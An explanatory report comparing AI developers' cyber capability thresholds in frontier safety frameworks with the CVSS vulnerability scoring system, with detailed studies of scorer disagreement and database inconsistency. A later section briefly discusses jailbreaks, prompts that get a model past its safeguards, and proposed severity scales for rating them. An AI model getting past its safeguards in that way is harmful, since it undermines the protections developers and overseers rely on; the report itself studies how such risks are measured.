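# Making cyber capability thresholds comparable across AI developers

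## Two kinds of rating: vulnerability severity and AI cyber capability

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability at which an AI developer has said it will examine a model more closely or protect it better. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all published such thresholds. Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and announces its own results. If one company's model has reached "High" and another's has not reached a "critical capability level", an outsider cannot readily tell which model is better at hacking.

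Computer security faced a similar problem in rating software flaws and adopted a common scale. Two decades of use have shown how such a scale works when people with different training and interests apply it. AI developers may be able to learn from that experience, but the two kinds of rating differ in ways that limit the comparison.

### Software flaws and their severity

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it, and writing one can take more skill than finding the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. A disclosed vulnerability normally gets a public identifier called a CVE. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in a logging component used by many Java programs, was a zero-day for about eight years, until a researcher reported it to the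 maintainers in November 2021. Exploits spread within days of its disclosure that December.

A severity rating helps the people who repair flaws decide which of many to fix first. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

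The words "high" and "critical" in that count come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Gomstyn and Jonker's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* describes it as an open framework that produces a severity score and a line of text recording the characteristics behind it. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The Log4Shell vulnerability scored 10. The line of text records the answers, so two analysts who disagree on a score can see which question they answered differently.

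Severity is narrower than risk. A flaw has the same basic CVSS score on a hospital's records server as on a test machine with no network connection. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, criticizes the score for leaving out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected system is public-facing and what the system does for its owner. US federal agencies nonetheless based their repair deadlines mainly on these scores for years.

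### Safety frameworks and what a threshold triggers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones, and METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a primer on the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds. These thresholds usually cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

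The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes an "if-then" structure in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, then the developer must judge whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough to release the model or continue training it. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released.

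Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. At the critical level for misuse, Google considers both security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and deployment measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its use. Before an external release, Google must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

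Other developers attach different consequences. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, requires safeguards before release at its High tier, and both before release and during development at its Critical tier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out, for each threshold it covers, what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

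Capability is only one thing a threshold can measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four approaches:

- A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It is easy to measure, but better methods extract more ability from the same calculation, so a small and dangerous model can slip under the limit while a large and harmless one exceeds it.
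- A risk threshold limits the estimated harm, usually as a probability together with a size. Aviation regulators set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have long experience of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable.
- A capability threshold names something a model can do. It is easier to test than a risk estimate, though it can miss how people would use the model after release.
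- An outcome threshold starts from an intolerable event and works back through the scenarios that could produce it, to see whether the model would make one of them possible.

The Forum found that most frameworks use capability thresholds, which it regards as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Capability thresholds do not state how much risk there is. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI does not attach quantitative probabilities to specific risks.

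Analysts can disagree even about what type of threshold a developer has set. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same text as an outcome-based threshold because it depends on additional expected harm. It adds that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold, which describes what the model can do, without yet meeting Google DeepMind's.

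Developers largely use three kinds of test to assess a model's cyber capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that anyone can repeat on another model. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must solve a contained security puzzle, often by breaking into a small target and retrieving a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model attempts an attack with many steps. The UK AI Security Institute uses a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps.

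The Frontier Model Forum describes known weaknesses in each kind of test. A model may have seen the answers to a benchmark or puzzle during training. Developers give their models different tools, which makes results hard to compare. Ranges resemble a real intrusion more closely but may not include defenders. A test that every strong model passes also can't separate one tier from the next, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that models were outgrowing the existing tests.

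### Agreement, validity and comparability

Suppose a curry house prints one, two or three chillies beside each dish. The rating has agreement if two of its cooks taste the same vindaloo and both give it three. One cook tasting it on two different days should also give it the same rating. The rating has validity if the dishes with three chillies are hotter than the dishes with one. It has comparability if a two-chilli dish here is as hot as a two-chilli dish at the restaurant across the road.

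Ratings can be consistent without being accurate or comparable. Cooks who judge spiciness by the redness of the sauce may all agree and still mislead customers, because redness is a poor guide to heat. Two restaurants may each rank their own dishes correctly but use "two chillies" for very different levels of heat, because one starts its scale at a korma and the other at whatever its regulars consider normal.

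The same distinctions apply to thresholds. On agreement, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion about a model. If a company's own assessors disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, its label is not stable enough for others to compare with their own.

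Even the validity of CVSS is disputed. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score risk in deployed AI systems, cites a critique by Kim and colleagues, who question whether CVSS is a proper index of severity at all. *CORTEX* still treats CVSS as a useful precedent for building a score from structured parts.

The frameworks of several Frontier Model Forum members require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, meaning the extra ability a person gains from the model. The Forum acknowledges that the subjectivity of such words may complicate efforts to set benchmarks that can be compared reliably across organizations.

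A compute threshold would do well on agreement and comparability, because a given amount of computation means the same thing at every company, but it would do badly on validity. A risk threshold is based directly on what matters, but two competent teams could produce very different risk estimates. A proposal for common tiers can also improve one property while worsening another, so a claim that it is better should specify on which property.

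Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, and developers have used different ones. In its 2025 report on risk taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum noted that Anthropic then measured a model's initial risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared a model with the tools currently available, including models that anyone can download. As those tools improve, a new model shows less uplift against Microsoft's baseline, but its uplift against a fixed baseline stays the same. The two companies could therefore reach different verdicts from the same scores on the same tests.

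### Why comparability matters

One developer's precautions do little if an attacker can use a competitor's model that is equally capable but less protected. Google writes that its measures would protect society ["only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection"](Google).

Anthropic makes a similar argument, calling safety a "collective action problem" in which the total risk depends on what several developers do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's first framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that Anthropic substantially revised the framework in February 2026, citing the collective action problem as the main reason.

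Anterola and colleagues describe how the problem could get worse. If outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one, release its model sooner and claim to meet much the same commitments as its rivals, who then feel pressure to weaken their own.

The frameworks also rely on comparisons between developers. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, since its own release would then add little risk. The Forum's 2025 account of OpenAI's framework describes a provision for adjusting safeguards if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on confidence that its competitors are doing the same. All of these clauses require a developer to judge another company's model or safeguards, and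 a common scale would give it a better basis for doing so.

There is a case for waiting to set a common scale. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it prefers to ask for a strong argument that the model is safe. It concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Microsoft likewise defends qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the science is young. If the industry fixed a scale too early, every company might measure the same wrong thing. That risk is a good reason to keep the tests open to revision, but a weaker reason to leave words such as "significant" undefined.

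### How far the comparison with CVSS goes

The nearest published link between the two subjects concerns jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for them in July 2026, with five levels from None to Critical. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating. A jailbreak resembles a software vulnerability fairly closely, in that many people can find one and a developer may have to sort through many of them, whereas a capability threshold concerns the ability of the model itself.

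No published work seems to apply the evidence on disagreement among CVSS scorers to capability thresholds. The comparison is therefore an inference, and it has several weak points.

The largest difference between the two kinds of rating is in the number of raters and of things rated. Many people score thousands of vulnerabilities on one scale, so a researcher can give the same vulnerability to several analysts and count how many agree. An AI developer rates a few models on its own scale, partly from evidence that it keeps private, and one company's single rating of a model isn't enough to calculate an agreement rate.

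Another difference is that a vulnerability in a given version of a program stays the same, while a model's measured ability changes with the tools and effort testers use to elicit it. Ratings can also change as other tools improve, and Anthropic's jailbreak draft uses Log4Shell as an example. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate at zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

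These differences could make AI capability ratings either more or less consistent than CVSS ratings. A developer can spend weeks assessing one model and consult several experts, which should make its rating more consistent than that of an analyst working through many CVEs. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the result, and it shares no fixed list of questions with its competitors. Evidence from CVSS can suggest where disagreement is likely to start, such as in wording that each rater must interpret alone, but it can't tell us how often two AI developers would disagree about the same model.

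## How a severity score is calculated and how far scorers disagree

To calculate a CVSS score, an analyst makes eight judgements about a vulnerability and enters them into a fixed formula. Two analysts who make the same judgements always get the same score.

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1, released in 2019, uses the same base score equation as version 3.0. FIRST has since released version 4.0, but the main studies of disagreement among scorers used earlier versions.

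### The eight metrics

The base score is calculated for a reasonable worst case, regardless of where the software runs. Organizations can use optional metrics to adjust it for their own systems, but vendors and databases typically publish only the base score.

Four of its metrics describe how easily an attacker could use the vulnerability:

- Attack Vector is where the attacker must be. The attack might work across the internet, only from a neighbouring network, only through access to the machine itself, or only by physically touching it.
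- Attack Complexity is whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.
- Privileges Required is whether the attacker needs no account, a basic account or an administrator's account.
- User Interaction is whether another person must do something first, such as open a file.

Three more metrics describe the damage. Confidentiality covers exposure of information, Integrity covers tampering with it, and Availability covers loss of the service. The remaining metric, Scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary, for example from a program into a system that the program has no authority over.

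Analysts must assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability and knows the target system well. A flaw that took an expert months to find can therefore score the same as one a beginner would notice.

Each answer has a numerical weight:

| Metric | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
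| Privileges Required | None 0.85; Low 0.62; High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability (each) | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Scope | No weight of its own; a change of scope alters the formula |

### The formula and a worked example

The formula has two parts. The exploitability sub-score multiplies the four weights for ease of attack by a constant:

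Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

The impact sub-score combines the three kinds of damage. When scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

Impact = 6.42 × Combined loss

Each additional kind of damage adds less to the impact score than the one before. A High rating on one of the three kinds gives an impact score of 3.6, and High ratings on all three give 5.9.

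If there is no impact, the base score is 0. Otherwise it is the sum of the two sub-scores, capped at 10 and always rounded up to one decimal place. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page from the US standards institute that runs the NVD, gives the example of 4.02, which becomes 4.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw over the network, without special conditions, an account or any action by a user. The attack causes High damage of all three kinds and leaves scope unchanged. The arithmetic is:

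- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Combined loss = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Base score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8 (Critical)

Now suppose a second analyst decides that the attacker needs a basic account. The two might differ on this if, say, the software lets anyone register. The weight for Privileges Required falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and nothing else changes:

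- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
- Base score = 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8 (High)

One judgement has lowered the flaw's score by a full point and taken it out of the Critical band. The score would also have been 8.8 if the analysts had agreed that no account was needed but that a user had to open a file, because needing an account and needing a user to act have the same weight. Only the line of text recording the analysts' answers shows which requirement they chose.

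A change of scope makes the formula more complicated:

Impact = 7.52 × (Combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵

When scope changes, the formula multiplies the sum of the two sub-scores by 1.08 before capping and rounding it. The weights for needing a basic or an administrator's account also rise, to 0.68 and 0.50. With this change, the flaw in the example would reach 10.73 before the cap and so score 10. Log4Shell's score of 10 must include a change of scope, because the highest possible score without one is 9.8.

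These differences can have practical consequences. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, cite the payment card industry's security standard, under which a merchant's systems should have no vulnerability with a base score above four. They call the cut-off arbitrary but easy to define as a requirement for a broad industry.

### How 196 practitioners scored the same flaws

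*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS at work in the winter of 2020–21. They had used it for an average of 6.5 years, and about half rated themselves advanced or expert.

The researchers asked three experienced scorers, and then 18 more, which metrics caused arguments, and chose to test Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They did not test agreement on the other five metrics, because answers to those depended too much on details that a short description leaves out. The results therefore provide little evidence about Privileges Required, the metric that changed in the worked example. They also can't be used to estimate an average rate of disagreement for CVSS as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose metrics that were likely to cause disagreement.

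Each person scored four of eight real vulnerabilities from written descriptions. Six were ordinary flaws:

- Two were memory errors, one in Google Chrome and one in Adobe Acrobat, that a malicious PDF could trigger.
- Two were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. In the reflected kind, the victim has to follow a crafted link. In the stored kind, the code sits on the site and runs for anyone who opens the page.
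- One was an SQL injection flaw, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query.
- One was a mobile banking app that failed to check a server's identity, so that someone intercepting the connection could impersonate the bank.

The table below shows how respondents split on seven of the judgements. The scores come from FIRST's formula, with each flaw's other metrics held at their published values.

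| Vulnerability | Metric | Answers (approximate) | Score under each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network 70%; Local 30% | 8.8 High; 7.8 High |
| Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local 60%; Network 40% | 7.8 High; 8.8 High |
| Banking app | Attack Vector | Network 60%; Adjacent 30% | 7.4 High; 6.8 Medium |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 76%; None 24% | 6.1 Medium; 7.2 High |
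| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 58%; None 42% | 5.4 Medium; 6.4 Medium |
| SQL injection | Scope | Unchanged 60%; Changed 40% | 7.2 High; 9.1 Critical |
| Google Chrome | Scope | Unchanged 60%; Changed 40% | 8.8 High; 9.6 Critical |

Respondents disagreed about the PDF flaws because the file usually arrives over the network but does its damage on the victim's machine. Under FIRST's guidance, the answer is Network for Chrome, which receives and opens the file itself, and Local for Acrobat, which opens a file that another program has fetched. Most respondents chose the recommended answer in both cases, but Wunder and colleagues point out that the advice is spread over several documents.

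Respondents disagreed about whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction when scoring stored cross-site scripting. It does in FIRST's published examples, and 58% of respondents agreed.

For Scope, the recommended answer is Changed for both cross-site scripting flaws and Unchanged for the SQL injection and PDF flaws, but respondents split about 60 to 40 in favour of Unchanged on all five. The answers depended more on the scorer than on the flaw.

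The researchers also calculated Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement that is 0 when answers vary as much as random ones would and 1 when everyone agrees. It was below 0.1 for Scope on every flaw and 0.02 for User Interaction on stored cross-site scripting. For Attack Vector it was 0.21 on Acrobat, 0.33 on Chrome and 0.75 on the banking app. The banking app's figure is much higher mainly because the coefficient treats the possible answers as ordered, so a split between Network and Adjacent, which are one step apart, counts as less disagreement than a split between Network and Local, which are two steps apart.

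Agreement on a metric is also a poor predictor of agreement on the final label. The banking app had the highest coefficient, but its two common answers fall in different severity bands. The Acrobat flaw had one of the lower coefficients for Attack Vector but stays in the High band either way.

The remaining two cases were security deficiencies, meaning weaknesses that can help an attacker but do no damage by themselves. One was a missing protective setting on a browser cookie, and the other was a server that revealed its software version. FIRST's rules give a score of zero, or None, where there is no impact, but only 7.1% of respondents gave that rating to the cookie setting and 9.2% to the server. One respondent admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector just to force a Low score, which defeats the purpose of asking separate questions.

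### What explained the differences

Wunder and colleagues compared respondents' answers with those implied by FIRST's published examples, and tested which personal factors were associated with better performance. They found no significant association for years of using CVSS, attendance at FIRST's training course (which few respondents had taken), or respondents' own ratings of how well they knew the documentation.

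Consulting the official documents while scoring helped. The strongest factor was the number of correct answers to seven questions about rules in those documents. One question was what Availability refers to. Under FIRST's rules, it means the performance and operation of the service, and losing data does not count. Only 38% chose that answer, and 57% included the data. Around 30% of respondents had never read the documentation.

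Together, the factors explained about 12% of the variation in performance. The researchers conclude from this that inconsistency has more to do with CVSS itself, such as its unclear metrics and scattered guidance, than with the people using it. The results for Scope support this conclusion. But the statistical model is weak, so other explanations remain possible, including carelessness and personal traits that the survey did not measure.

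Practitioners seem to know that scorers disagree. In their introduction, Wunder and colleagues report that 85% of respondents found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Their detailed results differ slightly. An overwhelming majority agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them, but only about half agreed that CVSS is too inconsistent, and about three quarters called it useful. One respondent liked the questions in CVSS but disliked the scoring.

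The survey may overstate how much scorers disagree in real work. Its respondents had only a short description of each flaw, while analysts usually know much more about the software. Colleagues also correct each other. Respondents said an average of about ten people were involved in an assessment, and 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores. But the typical assessment took five minutes, which leaves little time for discussion.

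### When the same person scores a flaw again

Nine months after the main survey, Wunder and colleagues invited 115 of the respondents to take part again, and 59 did. Each person scored two vulnerabilities they had scored before and two new ones, which served as distractors. The researchers reported that 68% of them rated severity differently the second time.

"Different" here means a change of severity band. A move from 6.9 to 7.0 counts, and a move from 7.0 to 8.9 does not. The figure is also a share of people, each of whom had two chances to change. Counting ratings gives a lower number:

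| Vulnerability | Repeat ratings | Same band | Lower band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server revealing its version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) were in a different band from the original. The changed ratings rose about as often as they fell, which suggests that the group had not simply become stricter or more lenient over the nine months.

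The choice of cases could have pushed the figure up, because Wunder and colleagues picked stored cross-site scripting and Acrobat after respondents had been less consistent on them than on the similar flaws. The other two cases were deficiencies that arguably don't belong in CVSS at all, but including them made little difference, as their rate of change (44%) was almost the same as for the two real vulnerabilities (42%).

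The main survey measures whether scorers agree with each other, while the follow-up measures whether the same scorer gives the same answers nine months later. Scorers could be consistent over time and still disagree with each other, because each might have a settled but different reading of Scope. Shared training might fix that, but it would help less with a scorer who has no settled reading and decides afresh each time. The follow-up indicates that at least some of the inconsistency comes from scorers deciding afresh, since a scorer's background changes little in that time.

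### Whether education and experience help

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) describes an experiment with 73 people. Allodi and colleagues later published a journal version. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had used version 3 of CVSS. After an introductory seminar, they had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from short descriptions.

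The researchers compared the answers with those of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS. They left out Scope, and Wunder and colleagues quote them as explaining that even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying its correct value.

Across the metrics, people with security knowledge had roughly 30% to 60% lower odds of making an error than those without it. When scoring the damage done to confidentiality, the untrained students were off by an average of 0.72 of a step, where a step is the distance between, for example, Low and High. The trained students and the professionals were both off by an average of 0.48.

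Professional experience added little to formal training. Professionals were clearly more accurate than trained students only on User Interaction, perhaps because they had seen more attacks that rely on someone clicking a link. Among the professionals, knowledge of attack techniques cut the odds of an error on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity by almost 60%, and each extra year of experience cut the odds by about 20% on User Interaction and Privileges Required. These estimates are based on the 13 professionals who completed a background questionnaire.

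One of the flaws scored in the experiment was in a Windows program for editing fax cover pages. The maintainers' answers give it a score of 7.8. A trained student's only mistake was to say that the attacker needed an account, which lowers the score to 7.3. A professional made a different mistake, assuming that no user had to open the file, which raises the score to 8.4. All three scores are High if scope is unchanged. An untrained student got all seven metrics wrong, for a score of 5.0, and reported being confident.

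Most errors were of only one step, and the overall severity scores were close to the maintainers'. These results are more favourable than those of Wunder and colleagues, but the experiment drew its flaws at random from a set that the maintainers had used to define the standard, and it omitted the worst metric.

The two studies also appear to disagree about experience, but they measured different kinds. Wunder and colleagues found no effect from years of using CVSS, and everyone they surveyed already used it. The 2018 experiment found that years of security work had an effect on two metrics. In both studies, specific knowledge predicted accuracy better than seniority did.

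*An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015) reports a larger study of version 2. According to Wunder and colleagues' summary, 384 participants each scored ten vulnerabilities, and 38% of their evaluations differed in severity from the NVD's. That figure compares each participant with the NVD, whose own scores can be wrong, so it does not measure how often participants disagreed with one another. Holm and Afridi suggested adding information about a vulnerability's scope. FIRST added a Scope metric in version 3.0, and Wunder and colleagues' respondents agreed less on it than on any other metric.

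### Testing the equation against its maintainers

Critics also object to the formula's arithmetic, which assigns exact numbers to loose categories such as Low and High. FIRST's specification does not justify these numbers or explain why one term is raised to the fifteenth power.

The formula looks strange because of how FIRST made it. The maintainers took a set of real vulnerabilities, answered the questions for each and labelled its severity. A contractor then adjusted an equation until its scores matched those labels as closely as possible. The maintainers accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended band, so a combination of answers that they considered High could come out as Medium or Critical.

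*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the equation captures its maintainers' opinions. It used the 66 most common of the 2,592 possible combinations of answers. Those 66 covered 90% of the CVEs that the NVD had scored under version 3.1. The most common combination, with 9,979 of 73,446 CVEs, was the one in the worked example that scores 9.8.

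Twelve volunteers from the maintainers' group compared the combinations two at a time and said which was more severe, or whether they were equal. They were asked to use their own opinion and ignore the existing scores. The work took 3.5 hours on average. The researchers used a voting procedure to merge the twelve rankings into one, then looked for scores that respected this ranking while staying as close as possible to the CVSS scores.

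The CVSS scores differed from those implied by the maintainers' ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 points at most. Of the 66 combinations, 65 fell in the same severity band under both. The exception had a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium), while the ranking implied 7.2 (High).

This was a fairly lenient test. Many sets of scores can fit one ranking, and the researchers deliberately used the closest set they could find. They did not test the other combinations, and all twelve volunteers were co-authors who knew CVSS well. Agreement with the maintainers also doesn't prove that the maintainers are right about which vulnerabilities do the most harm. Mell and colleagues accept that the arithmetic is mostly invalid mathematically, and defend the scores only as a way to rank vulnerabilities. On that view, a vulnerability scoring 8 is worse than one scoring 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

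The maintainers did not agree closely. On average, two of them gave conflicting answers on 22.5% of pairs and put the pair in opposite orders on 14.4%. One volunteer, whose first ranking was an outlier, repeated the exercise and contradicted their earlier answers on 27.9% of pairs. Another had ranked everything backwards by mistake, and the researchers corrected this.

### Arithmetic or judgement

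Two people who give the same vulnerability different base scores must have answered the questions differently, because the formula is the same for both. The formula determines how much a different answer changes the score. In the table of survey answers, choosing one common answer over the other moves the score by 0.6 to 1.9 points and changes the severity band in four of the seven disputes. The equation differed from its maintainers' combined opinion by at most 0.40 points. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that clearer questions would improve consistency much more than a better equation would.

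The maintainers had the same complete answers about the flaw and still disagreed over which combination was worse. CVSS keeps such disagreements out of the base score by fixing the weights for everyone. An analyst who thinks losing a service matters more than losing secrets can't change the score to reflect that. Scorers can still disagree about the facts of the flaw and what the questions mean.

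AI developers have no shared weights of this kind, so they can disagree both about what a model can do and about which abilities matter enough to cross a threshold. Scope had a published definition with examples, yet practitioners who used CVSS every week still split 60 to 40 on it, whatever the correct answer was. This suggests that publishing a definition with examples would not be enough to make assessors agree.

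## Disagreement between databases and scoring systems, and the attempted remedies

Most people who rely on CVSS look up scores in a database such as the NVD, or in a notice from the organization that reported the flaw, instead of scoring flaws themselves. The organizations that publish these scores have trained analysts and house rules, so their scores might be more consistent than those of individual practitioners. Researchers have tested this by looking for contradictions within one database and by comparing the scores that different organizations gave the same flaw.

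### Similar descriptions with different scores

In *The Flaw Within* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues searched the NVD for flaws with similar descriptions but different scores, using the 124,034 entries scored under version 3 of CVSS.

Their software grouped descriptions by meaning and then by type of flaw. A second program picked out details that affect severity, such as whether the attacker had logged in, and kept two descriptions together only if those details matched. Without this step, the software could have treated "authenticated user" and "unauthenticated attacker" as nearly the same.

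The researchers found 2,234 groups of entries with word-for-word identical descriptions, and 528 of these groups (24%) contained different scores. When they also counted descriptions with the same meaning, 12,866 entries, or about 10% of all entries, belonged to a group with inconsistent scores. One odd score was enough to count every entry in its group, so 12,866 is not a count of wrong scores. The sorting was also only 79% accurate on 1,000 entries that two of the researchers had sorted by hand.

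Many of the gaps were large. In the groups with similar descriptions, a noticeable cluster of scores lay about two points above or below the group's average, and two points is the width of the whole High band.

Privileges Required differed most often, in 39% of the inconsistent groups with identical descriptions and in about half of those with similar ones. Individual practitioners disagreed about Scope more than about any other metric, but it seldom differed in these groups, possibly because a single database can apply one reading of Scope throughout, whether or not that reading is correct.

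Sometimes the description was wrong. Three flaws in HPE's Data Protector software had the same one-sentence description but scored 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. The researchers checked the original write-ups and found that all three scores fitted the flaws. Someone had apparently pasted the description of the worst flaw into the other two entries. In another group, the scores were wrong. Two entries were scored as requiring no user action, although the attacker had to persuade someone to click a link. The study's totals include both kinds of mistake and don't show how common each is.

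### When two organizations score the same flaw

Several hundred CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), rather than the NVD, issue CVE identifiers. They include software vendors, security researchers, open-source projects and companies that run bug bounties. A CNA can publish its own severity score, and for years the NVD then added a second one.

The two scores often differ. The security company VulnCheck found conflicting scores for about 14,000 (56%) of the almost 25,000 flaws that both NIST and a vendor had scored. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) examined a larger set that ran to January 2025 and covered six types of CNA, and found that the scores differed for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 flaws with two scores.

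The average hides large differences between organizations. The table below shows the metric on which each of six CNAs most often disagreed with the NVD.

| CNA | Flaws scored by both | Most disputed metric | Share of flaws on which it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 335 | Attack Complexity | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 1,905 | Privileges Required | 11% |
| Wordfence | 2,132 | User Interaction | 45% |
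| Qualcomm | 829 | Privileges Required | 46% |
| Intel | 540 | Attack Complexity | 50% |
| VulDB | 4,742 | Confidentiality | 82% |

Wordfence disagreed with the NVD about User Interaction in almost half of cases but about Attack Vector in only two of 2,132. Careless errors would probably be spread more evenly across metrics, so the pattern suggests that some organizations consistently interpret a metric differently from the NVD.

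It is less clear whether vendors score their own products too harshly or too leniently. When scores conflict, the regression by Zhang, Massacci and Zhang puts vendors about 0.3 points below the NVD and researchers well below it, once its baseline of about 1.5 points below the NVD is included. The paper reports that vendors tend to be 1.2 points above the NVD and researchers 1.1 points below it, but those figures compare each type of CNA with the other types. The regression explains only about 12% of the variation, so it is weak evidence of vendor bias in either direction.

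To find out why scores differ, the researchers consulted the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts, and matched their explanations to 12 example flaws. The two most common explanations were that the public description left out something a scorer needed and that the CNA had information the NVD lacked. Each applied to five examples. NVD analysts said they may assume the worst case when information is missing.

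Some disagreements were legitimate. A version of Linux that switches on extra protections by default may be less exposed to a flaw than one that doesn't, so their suppliers can correctly give the same flaw different scores. One CVE can also cover several ways to attack, and scorers may base their scores on different ones.

The answers varied for a flaw in runC, a program for running software in isolated containers. Those from the NVD and the Linux supplier Canonical give a score of 8.6, Red Hat's give 7.7 and SUSE's give 7.5. Two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves also reached 7.7, but with different answers from Red Hat's. Red Hat thought the attack was complex and needed no privileges, while the analysts thought it was simple and needed high privileges.

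### Fewer second opinions in 2026

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang also report that disagreement has fallen. Before February 2025, 48% of CNAs differed from the NVD on at least one metric for their median flaw, compared with 16% between then and March 2026. But this measure counts a CNA and the NVD as agreeing on a flaw that only the CNA has scored. The NVD had a large backlog, so missing scores may explain part of the improvement.

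NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April the NVD would no longer routinely give a second score to flaws that a CNA had already scored, though users can still request one. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up.

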